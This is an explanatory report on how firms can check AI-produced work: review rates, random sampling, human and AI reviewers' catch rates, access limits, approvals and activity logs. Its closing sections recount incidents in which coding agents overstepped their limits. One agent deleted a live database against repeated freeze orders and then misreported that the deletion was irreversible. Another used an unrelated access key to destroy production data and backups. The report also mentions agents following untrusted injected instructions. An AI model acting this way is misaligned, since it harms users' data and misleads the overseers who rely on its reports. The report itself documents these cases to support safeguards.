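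Comparisons at a single target can also mislead. Two Chinese models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, but Qwen needed nearly twice as much review at 76%. It used too few confidence levels near the cut-off, so the policy had to overshoot the target. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels in the half of the cases that set the cut-off, and it qualified only when a person checked everything. A firm should therefore compare systems at several targets, including the one it needs.

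Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services for AI, so the company benefits if firms decide that accuracy scores aren't enough and that they need this sort of evaluation. Still, the paper reports results that don't fit its own argument. The researchers expected that sending every "can't tell" answer to a person would waste reviewers' time, but on average, combining this rule with a confidence cut-off required slightly less review than using confidence alone.

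READY counts all wrong answers equally unless the user adds a limit on the worst losses. The clinical results don't include such a limit, which would be hard to test because the worst 1% of 375 cases is about four cases, far too few to estimate the size of a rare disaster.

### What makes selective review cheaper

When an AI system doesn't state its confidence, the firm has less to go on in deciding which items to check first. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of document work from regulated finance, and calculated how much a person would have to check to keep errors below 1% of the extracted facts or other items. When the system only did the task, a person would have to check 100%. When it also had to cite a source and state its confidence for each item, the figure fell to 49%, although errors stayed within the limit in only 17 of 20 set-ups. Having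 the AI check its own work as well lowered the figure to 44% but took almost twice as long, and errors stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 set-ups.

The benefit varied by task. The AI's confidence was almost useless for summaries of long documents, where it was higher for a correct statement than for a wrong one only slightly more than half the time. The sample was small, and four of the six tasks used artificial documents that were tidier than real ones. Ahuja's 100% also applies only if a reviewer has nothing but the AI's confidence to go by. A firm could still rank documents by type, length, client or amount of money.

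He also shows how easy it is to underestimate how much review is needed. Choosing the cut-off after seeing which answers were wrong made it seem that people needed to check only 37.5% of the answers from the version without confidence scores.

Another way to save money is to tell reviewers where in the document to look. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this for American food assistance, where officials sometimes miscalculate a household's benefits. In one approach, a statistical model scores cases by risk, and a reviewer searches the risky ones for errors. Another combines the risk scores with an AI system that flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In the typical state, reaching the government's error threshold cost about seven times as much with risk scores alone as with the combined approach.

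In the review rule, a flag lowers c and raises k. Chohlas-Wood assumes that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one section of a case takes ten minutes and works 50% of the time. Nobody has yet measured how well AI finds such errors in real case files. The errors are those of human caseworkers, but firms could ask an AI system that drafts documents for something similar, such as a link from each figure to the page it came from.

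Flags can't catch errors that leave no trace in the documents. If an applicant never mentions a second job, for example, the file contains no discrepancy to flag. In the simulation, flags alone quickly brought California below the threshold but could never do so for Massachusetts, because too many of its errors were of this kind.

### Why a random sample is still needed

A firm that reviews only its riskiest documents learns a lot about them but nothing about the rest, so it can get the wrong impression of the AI's overall accuracy.

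Suppose the invented firm's ranking gets worse, perhaps because it has taken on a new type of client. The riskiest 30% now contain only half of the 200 errors instead of 80%, so reviewers find 70 errors a month instead of 112. The AI still makes 200 errors, and the firm's monthly cost has risen from $52,200 to $69,000. But a manager who sees reviewers finding fewer errors may conclude that the AI has improved and cut the review team.

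Checking a random sample of the unreviewed documents would reveal the change. A sample of 300 a month costs $1,200. Each check costs $4 and saves at most $1.60, so the review rule wouldn't justify it, but the firm pays for the sample to learn whether errors have become more common. That takes several months. Reviewers would find about one error a month in the sample before the change and three after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Over six months, they would find about seven errors without the change and about eighteen with it, a difference much harder to dismiss as chance.

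Tax authorities face the same problem. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, aims most of its investigations at risky taxpayers but picks a small number at random. Its *Enquiry Manual* tells staff never to reject a random case because it looks low risk, since the random cases show whether the targeting works. A firm needs the same rule for its reviewers, who will be tempted to skip a routine letter the system has marked safe.

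A firm that checks a random sample can still make use of the AI's stated confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sorts AI outputs into bands by stated confidence, samples at random within each band, and weights the results by the size of the band. The resulting estimate of accuracy is sound even if the AI's confidence is badly off, because confidence only determines how the outputs are grouped. The firm can then check more outputs from the bands where it is least certain of the AI's accuracy.

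An auditor who misses errors will make the AI look better than it is. The UK tax authority, HMRC, has the same problem when it estimates unpaid tax. It uses random sampling to account for cases it didn't audit, but its auditors also miss some unpaid tax in the cases they check. HMRC's *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (2020) corrects for this by multiplying the amount they find, by about 1.9 for people with business income. Likewise, a firm whose auditors find 70% of errors should divide the number they find by 0.7. It should also give auditors more time than ordinary reviewers, because each error they miss lowers the estimate for many unchecked documents.

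### Changing the review rate over time

People should check all of a new AI system's work at first, even if the system passed its acceptance test. This protects clients while the firm learns how the system behaves, and it produces the data needed for a risk ranking.

The firm can then reduce review one type of document at a time, once it has good evidence that the error rate is below the break-even point, c ÷ (k × L). For the invented firm, that is $4 ÷ (0.7 × $400), or about 1.4%. By the rule of three, the firm would need about 210 documents without an error to show that the rate is below this, but because reviewers find only 70% of errors, it needs about 300 in which they find none. The low-risk group, with a true error rate of 0.57%, would pass that test only about 30% of the time. A longer record works better, since seven errors found in 1,800 documents would put the highest plausible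 rate at about 1.0%, which is low enough to stop checking that group for ordinary errors.

A firm can also justify less review when errors cost less or checks cost more, and a better ranking lets it stop reviewing documents it used to include only as a precaution. In the environmental study, the share of cases sent to a person ranged from 1.7% when a missed problem cost no more than a review to 44% when it cost hundreds of times as much. Two departments using the same AI system may therefore need very different review rates.

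Several events should lead the firm to raise the review rate again. After a model update or a change of instructions, it should return to full review until the new version has passed its tests. It should also review more when the AI is given new document types or larger contracts, or when errors in the random sample increase. After a serious near miss, the firm should also reassess its estimate of the worst loss.

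It makes sense to raise the checking rate quickly and lower it slowly, because checking too little can lose more time than checking too much. In Lijo's example, when errors are common enough that some checking is always worthwhile, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per document, including the time missed errors take up later, while one who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses seven minutes.

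Lijo also tested the effect of too much trust by having an AI model review short financial briefs. When he told the model that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. People may react differently, but a firm that tells its reviewers the AI is nearly always right should check whether they still open the sources.

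## Making checks by people and software catch errors

A firm's review rate measures how much of the AI's work people check, not how many errors they find. In the invented firm, 2% of documents contain an error that costs $400. Checking every document for $4 each pays off only if reviewers find more than half of those errors. In one recent experiment, people caught about 54% of an AI agent's wrong answers. In another, people fixed 39% of the silent errors in an AI agent's code. A firm that assumes its reviewers do much better may spend more on checks than it saves.

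### Why reviewers miss errors

People who supervise a machine that is usually right tend to stop checking it closely. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that supervisors of automated systems also lose the practice they need to step in when something fails. One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for the paper described their own automation bias: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

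Automation bias can be a rational response to software that is usually right, as well as a result of laziness. If 98% of documents are right, a reviewer who approves them all without reading them will be right 98% of the time and save herself the effort. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on an AI system and how much they have reason to. They warn that severe failures may be too rare to close that gap.

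Even people who are trying to find something miss a larger share of the targets when there are few of them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. The classic experiments involve visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, so the effect may differ for errors in documents. If it does carry over, a better AI will help clients less than expected. For example, if an AI makes 200 errors and checkers catch 70% of them, 60 get through. If an upgrade halves the errors to 100 but checkers then catch only 50%, 50 still get through.

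Reviewers may also be tired, rushed or unqualified. Someone who has to approve 100 reports in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. Dissanayake and colleagues cite research linking repeated checking of AI-written code to fatigue. A reviewer who needs her manager's permission to hold back a report will probably ask only about the worst ones.

### Three studies of people checking a web agent

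Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, logs its steps with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find the agent's errors, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Even with a person supervising, the outcome was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve comparisons of ticket prices at the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the aquarium tasks, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and they didn't get the right answer either. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed a log that listed three items added to the cart when there were only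 two.

The second study had participants check an agent's finished answers with three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linked to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the list. Checking with the list also took the longest, at almost nine minutes per answer. Each summary was used for different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still copy the wrong price.

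In the third study, the researchers built the list into the log, linked each requirement to its evidence and compared this display with the original. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants were correct in 37 of 48 judgments (77%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (73%) with the original.

That small gain of two correct judgments came from participants rejecting fewer right answers, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, about 54%, with either display.

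People were faster and more confident with the new display. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer, instead of 271. When they wrongly accepted one, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The study had so few participants that the gain in speed could be chance, and it may have missed a real improvement in accuracy.

The display may have encouraged false confidence because its check marks were based on the agent's own log. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green tick. A firm that asks its AI to fill in the reviewer's checklist will have the same problem.

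### Checks that could not expose the error

Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment with 36 people who had at least basic Python programming skills. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic test in two, and passed the test but contained a silent error in the other two. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions. Before handing over the code, they could read it, run it or question the agent.

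They fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors, or 39%. In 65 cases they did at least one further check rather than relying on the test alone, and most of the failures came later.

| How far the participant got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did at least one extra check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

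(Participants fixed the other two errors without going through all these stages.)

In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge didn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Many participants ran checks that the faulty code could pass, and five produced evidence of an error without realising what it meant.

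Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had succeeded. They rated it four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where the error remained. Firms therefore learn little from asking reviewers how sure they are.

Expertise mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A firm that replaces its analysts with reviewers who know the AI tool but not the subject may therefore miss more errors.

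The 39% catch rate is specific to this study. The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the errors, and one participant admitted trying less hard because the stakes felt low. The share of errors participants fixed also varied by task, from 8% to 75%.

### How developers review agents at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched the agents work. They mostly reviewed the finished code, and many took shortcuts, such as judging the work by the agent's plan, skimming the changes or treating passing tests as proof that the code was right.

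The developers also tended to trust the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," the developer said, adding that every line had "looked legit". Any record of who had checked what would still show this review as complete.

Other developers were stricter. One read and approved every line of important code because colleagues would ask about it in meetings. Several found agents' code slow to review because they hadn't written it. Each correction could also mean starting the review again, since the agent might have changed something else too. Software that highlights every difference between two versions can reduce that work.

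Dhanorkar and colleagues think developers need the shortcuts to handle the amount of work that agents produce. That may be right, particularly since these developers mostly gave agents small tasks. The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, and the tools have changed since 2025.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Patients suing the American health insurer Cigna say its doctors didn't really review the claims they denied. Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to pick out claims whose diagnosis codes didn't match its coverage policies. It then sent them to its doctors, who could sign off on a denial. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported that the doctors signed off without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told them.

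The patients allege that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. At that speed, a doctor would get through 3,000 claims an hour. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the figure inaccurate and says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

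Even if the 1.2-second figure is right, it doesn't show how many denials were wrong. Cigna argues that PxDx identified claims it had a right to deny. If the matching was accurate, there may have been few errors for a doctor to find. But a doctor who spends a second on each claim can't catch them, so the whole process has the same error rate as PxDx. Cigna also says its doctors would overturn a denial on appeal if they received evidence that the treatment was necessary. That check depends on patients noticing the mistake and appealing.

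The case is still at an early stage. In March 2025 a federal court in California dismissed the patients' main claim, for the benefits themselves, along with three of the six named plaintiffs. It allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to continue. The unfair competition claim relies partly on a California law that the plaintiffs say requires licensed doctors, rather than computers, to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. A fourth plaintiff left under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed on 12 August, so two remain.

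By 24 August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna and the plaintiffs asked for deadlines of 29 October for the plaintiffs' request to represent other patients and January 2027 for Cigna's response. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. The court had not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

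### What software can check

Software can apply the same check to every document without tiring, and it is no more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. It works best where a program can test whether the work is correct. Reid and colleagues contrast computer code, which other programs can test, with legal work, which a qualified person must assess. Most business documents contain some material that software can check and some that needs a qualified person's judgment.

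| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every cited source exists | Invented cases, papers and reports | Real sources that don't support the claim |
| Every quotation appears in its source | Invented or altered quotations | Quotations out of context, and wrong paraphrases |
| Totals match their parts and an outside record | Missing rows and mistyped digits | A wrong figure that the outside record shares |
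| Values obey fixed rules | Missing, impossible or unusual values | Plausible wrong values, and cases that no rule covers |

A simple search for each source would probably have caught the invented cases in Couvrette and the nonexistent papers in Deloitte's reports. If the search finds nothing, a person should check whether the source exists, because no database is complete.

Checking that a source supports a claim is harder, because software can match a quotation word for word, but a paraphrase requires judgment. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that AI systems show the exact passage behind each claim and mark what is evidence and what is inference. A reviewer can then compare the claim with the passage instead of searching the whole source, such as a 60-page lease.

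Reconciling totals works only if the second figure comes from an independent source. In the failed pizza order, comparing the agent's log with its own summary would have found nothing wrong, but comparing the log with the cart would have revealed the missing item. For the same reason, a firm should check payments against the bank's records, not the AI's list of payments. Counting a table's rows after an edit can detect the kind of deletion that DELEGATE-52 measured, but not a changed number in a remaining row.

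Fixed rules can catch some of the errors that the old staff would have noticed. A rule that flags any freight figure more than three times last year's would catch the tenfold error that the analyst spotted. But it would miss a rent that is 10% too low, which could do more harm if the client's decision is close.

People also have to make sure that automatic checks test for the right things. In the coding experiment, all the silent errors passed the automatic test because it didn't cover the relevant requirement. Some participants asked the agent to write more tests, but if an agent has misunderstood a requirement, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding. Even when a computer has checked every step of a mathematical proof, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what its authors claim (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*).

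### AI reviewers and their cost

Human checking uses up part of the time that AI saves. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. A second AI system could take over some of this work, including judgments too vague for fixed rules, such as whether a paraphrase is fair.

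AI review could also be very cheap. Suppose an AI reviewer checks all 10,000 of the invented firm's documents for 10 cents each. It finds 70% of the 200 errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct documents, and a person then settles each flag correctly for $4. The AI reviewer costs $1,000, settling the 630 flags costs $2,520, and the 60 missed errors cost $24,000. With $5,000 for the drafting AI, the total is $32,520 a month, compared with $52,200 when people review the riskiest 30%. The AI reviewer would still be cheaper if it found more than about 45% of the errors.

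That comparison leaves out the rare $2 million error, which an AI reviewer might miss for the same reason the drafting AI made it.

Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers help. Research from 2024 found that panels of small, varied models judged text better than a single large model across six sets of tasks. In Ahuja's tests, having the AI check its own work only slightly reduced the need for human review. Gusev and Bernal Neira had AI agents carry out research in several scientific fields, with a fresh agent reviewing each result. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked so far. That is encouraging, but the original work may have had no major errors for the reviewing agents to catch.

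### Nine judges worth two votes

An AI reviewer helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that adding reviewers may not solve the problem.

In two of the three main sets of items, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each set and counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people.

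To estimate how many independent opinions the panel provided, he used a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are unrelated (r = 0), and as one vote if they all make exactly the same errors (r = 1). On the first set, r was 0.391, so the panel counted as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. On the other two sets, it counted as 2.4 and 2.5. At a correlation of 0.391, no number of judges could count as more than about 2.6 votes.

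On the first set, the panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8% on that set and beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on the other two. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Agreement among models was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items in the first set, and that answer was wrong about 9% of the time. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the answer more when they agreed. That is reasonable up to a point, but both agents may have made the same mistake.

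These numbers may not apply to a firm's documents. The models are older than those a firm would use in December 2026. Kohli also deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, whereas checking a rent against a lease has a much clearer answer. The 2024 result in favour of panels is consistent with Kohli's, because it compared panels with the average single judge rather than the best one. A firm that can find out which model reviews its documents best may do as well with that model alone as with a panel.

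In the invented firm, the first AI reviewer misses 60 of 200 errors. If a second reviewer finds 70% of those, 18 remain. If it has exactly the same blind spots, all 60 remain despite the cost of the second review. The firm can check which case is closer to the truth by running both reviewers on its acceptance-test cases and counting the errors that both miss. It should also give reviewers the source documents and the original instructions, but not the explanation from the AI that did the work, which might lead them to the same mistake.

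### Remedies and the evidence for them

Some ways of making human review work have experimental support, while the case for others rests mainly on reasoning.

| Remedy | Basis |
|---|---|
| Planted errors | Experiments demonstrate that they measure the catch rate; weaker evidence that feedback raises it |
| Checking against the source | Two experiments point this way, but neither isolates the effect |
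| Limits on workload | Mainly reasoning, with some support from time spent |
| A reviewer who did not commission the work | Reasoning |
| Power to reject | Reasoning |

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A firm can measure its catch rate by putting known errors into documents and counting how many its reviewers find. It should choose the kinds of errors its AI made in the acceptance test, keep a list of them, and have software block each altered document until someone removes the error. Reviewers should know that the firm does this, but not which documents it has altered.

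If reviewers find 27 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 54%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 68%. That range narrowly excludes the 70% assumed for the invented firm. The firm should keep separate figures for each kind of error, because reviewers who find nearly every misspelt name but almost no altered payment terms could have a respectable average and still miss the errors that cost the most.

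The measured rate may be too high, because planting errors makes them more common, which could keep reviewers more alert than usual. The firm can compare the rate with the real errors that later turn up in audits and complaints.

Telling reviewers what they missed may also improve their work. In the coding experiment, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely than before to do extra checks, but they aimed those checks better. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

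The effect of a single warning may fade quickly. Participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the result is only suggestive, but it is a reason for firms to spread planted errors through the year instead of running one annual exercise.

### Checking against the source

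To learn whether a report is true, a reviewer has to compare it with something outside it, because rereading mostly shows her whether it makes sense. For the warehouse report, she could note the rent in the lease before looking at the figure in the draft. She could also list in advance what must be true of a correct report, for example that every freight figure covers the same year.

In the coding experiment, participants fixed the error in 26 of the 35 cases where they had produced evidence that exposed it, and in 2 of the 36 cases where they had not. Better programmers may have been more likely to find such evidence, so the comparison may exaggerate how much a change of method alone would help. The list of requirements and assumptions in Microsoft's second study also led to more correct judgments than the flowchart, but the tasks differed.

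Kasneci and Kasneci suggest requiring reviewers to justify important decisions in their own words. Ticking a box marked "checked" is much easier than writing "rent matches clause 4 of the lease", which is hard to do honestly without opening the lease. They also note that the AI's explanations don't reliably stop people from accepting wrong recommendations, so a firm shouldn't treat them as a substitute for the source.

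### Workload, independence and the power to reject

In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time went into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviewers find more errors. But opening the sources takes some minimum time, which a firm can find by timing a careful review. If its reviewers regularly approve documents faster than that, it should reduce their workload or stop counting those approvals as checks. It can also plant errors, compare the share that reviewers catch in the first and last hours of a shift, and use the result to set a daily limit on reviewing.

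Someone who commissioned a piece of work may be too ready to accept it. In Microsoft's first study, one participant noticed that the agent had returned only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough". That was reasonable for recipes, but a manager with a report due may treat a missing lease the same way. A reviewer with no deadline has less reason to, but she may know less about what the client wanted, so she needs the original brief, and the review may take longer.

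She also needs the power to stop a document without asking the person who wants it sent. If the firm judges her by how many documents she approves, she may use that power less than she should. Formal authority isn't enough. By Cigna's own account, its doctors approved a denial only if they agreed with it, so they had formal authority to refuse. A firm should therefore check how often its reviewers reject documents. If the AI makes errors in 2% of documents and a reviewer has approved 2,000 in a row, she has probably let through about 40 documents with errors.

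## Limiting what the AI may do, recording it and taking the work back

A reviewer with the power to reject a report can keep it from reaching the client. But if an AI agent has already paid an invoice, emailed a customer or deleted a file, checking its work can't prevent a mistake. The firm may be able to repair the damage, though often only in part. Restoring the correct price list, for example, doesn't retract the quotes an agent has sent using the wrong one.

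*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving AI agents, of which 72 caused harm in real use. Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers or tests by AI companies. Like the database of court cases, the catalogue can't provide an error rate. In 82 of the incidents, the main cause was that the agent followed instructions from a source it shouldn't have trusted. Another 79 involved no such instructions. In 27 of these, the agent took a high-impact step that would require a confirmation, a limit or narrower access in a human process. In another 27 it went beyond its task, and in 25 it acted on the wrong thing, such as the wrong recipient or amount. Firms have long had controls against all three kinds of mistake when people make them.

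### Access and spending limits

Under the principle of least access, an agent can reach only what its task requires. The agent that drafts the warehouse report needs to read the firm's rent and freight data, but it doesn't need to change them or use the payment system. The software has to enforce these limits, because an agent might not follow a written instruction.

Access limits take little effort to run because nobody has to watch the agent, but someone has to set them up and adjust them when the work changes. An agent can also still make mistakes within its limits. Software practitioners who took part in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do.

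For an agent that pays suppliers, the firm needs a limit on the total as well as on each payment. A limit of $2,000 per payment wouldn't stop an agent from paying the same $1,900 invoice 50 times, at a cost of $95,000. With a daily limit as well, the firm can work out the most it could lose:

largest loss = daily limit × days until someone notices

If the daily limit is $20,000 and nobody looks at the account over a three-day weekend, the firm could lose $60,000. It can cut the possible loss to $20,000 by having someone check the account every day, or by lowering the limit at weekends.

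### Approval before irreversible steps

Shi and DiFranzo argue that supervising an AI agent less moves the work of checking it instead of removing it. If nobody watches each step, someone has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, check the result and repair any damage. If the firm does none of this, the work falls to whoever the agent's actions affect, such as a customer who has to prove that a booking is wrong. They therefore want firms to require approval mainly just before steps that matter and are hard to reverse. An agent that books flights, for example, would ask before the purchase and show the exact itinerary, price and travellers.

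Having a person approve only the irreversible actions could save a great deal of time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, a person who spends ten seconds approving each one needs almost 28 hours. If she approves only the irreversible 0.8%, she can spend two minutes on each of those 80 actions and finish in 2 hours and 40 minutes.

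The share will be higher for some agents. Nearly half the actions in Anthropic's sample were in software engineering, where an agent may read dozens of files before it changes one. An agent that mostly sends emails or payments takes mostly irreversible steps, so the firm may have to set limits by amount or recipient instead. Anthropic also used its own model, Claude, to classify the actions, and often couldn't see what its customers' systems did with an action afterward.

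Asking for approval at every step takes time, and it also tires reviewers until they stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of approval requests. This doesn't by itself prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) offers more direct evidence. In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage it examined, the user had switched to automatic approval, where the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. If a firm requires too many approvals, its staff may therefore turn on automatic approval and stop reviewing requests altogether.

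*Let the Agent Do It?* adds that people may repeatedly approve the same action because they are tired or facing a deadline, without trusting the agent more. A long run of approvals is therefore a poor reason to give an agent more permissions.

Approval requests often give people too little information to judge the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most requests in products on the market show only the raw command. A manager who can't be expected to know what a line of code will delete can still judge a plain description, such as "delete the live customer database and its backups; this can't be undone". Even a clear description may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. An email to a client looks harmless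 unless the approver knows that the attached figures came from another client's file.

Some users let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting can work well for a long draft, but not for a deletion that takes a few seconds.

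The case for concentrating approval on steps that can't be undone still rests mainly on reasoning. Shi and DiFranzo themselves call for experiments that vary when people approve the work and measure how many errors they catch.

### Separate accounts and activity records

Each agent should have its own account. The incident catalogue describes coding agents that published internal screenshots under employees' accounts. The log then shows the employee's name, and the firm has to work out whether the employee or an agent acted. Separate accounts also let the firm shut out one agent without locking out an employee or stopping the other agents.

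A good activity record lets someone who wasn't there reconstruct what an AI agent did. For a refund, it should show who asked for it, which permission allowed it, how much went to which account, who approved it and whether the payment arrived. The entries should come from the systems the agent used, not from the agent itself, and the agent shouldn't have permission to change them. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each action a reference number, so that a customer can challenge it without seeing the firm's internal log. They also warn that recording everything can expose private data to people who don't need it.

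Developers describe how they record an AI agent's actions better than how they limit or undo them. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. Of these, 37 clearly described activity records, six the point at which someone could stop an action, and two a way to recover from a mistake. Shi and DiFranzo chose detailed documents, one person did the main coding, and the systems may have controls that the documents leave out. The counts are still a useful warning to buyers that a supplier with a detailed log may have no way to undo the actions recorded in it.

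### Alarms and a tested way to stop

An alarm needs a threshold and a person who has to respond. If a firm normally gets four complaints a week about its AI's work, and they arrive independently, ten or more will come in by chance in fewer than 1% of weeks. An alarm set at ten would therefore rarely go off for no reason. But if the complaint rate doubled, ten or more would arrive in only about 28% of weeks, and the firm would wait three or four weeks on average for the alarm, so it also needs one on the error rate in its random sample. A single complaint about a loss that nobody can reverse should trigger a response by itself.

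A warning does little good if nobody corrects the error. In 31% of the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something flagged a problem, but no response corrected the error.

To stop an agent, a firm has to disable its account, cancel its pending payments and messages, and find out what it has already done. The firm should practise this at a quiet time and measure how long it takes from the order to stop until the agent's last action. As Reid and colleagues explain, however, a firm has full control only over a system in which it governs every agent, so it can't recall an order that a supplier's agent has already accepted.

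Wang and colleagues note that an agent restored to an earlier state can repeat actions it has already taken, including payments. They judged that going back to the moment before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. The firm therefore needs a list of completed actions and a corrected instruction before it restarts the agent.

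### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. SaaStr hadn't realised that the app used a single database for both testing and live records. Lemkin declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, eleven times in capital letters. After getting empty search results, the agent ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

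The agent then wrongly told him that the deletion was irreversible. According to The Stack, Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, and the rollback restored the data.

The cheapest way to prevent the loss would have been to give the agent a separate test database and no access to the live one. Replit announced this change within 72 hours. Testing a restore before the project began would have shortened the incident, because Lemkin would have known that the rollback worked instead of relying on the agent's answer.

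According to Replit, the agent now edits a test database separate from the live one, but if it deletes a table or column there, publishing the app deletes it from the live database too. Someone should therefore read the list of changes before publishing.

### PocketOS and a deletion in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

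The agent was working in a test environment when its login details failed to match. In a file unrelated to its task, it found an access key, a code that programs use in place of a password. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent used the key to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that PocketOS relied on, which were on the same volume. The agent had instructions, in both the project's rules and Cursor's, not to take destructive steps unless asked.

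On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the lost data by 27 April.

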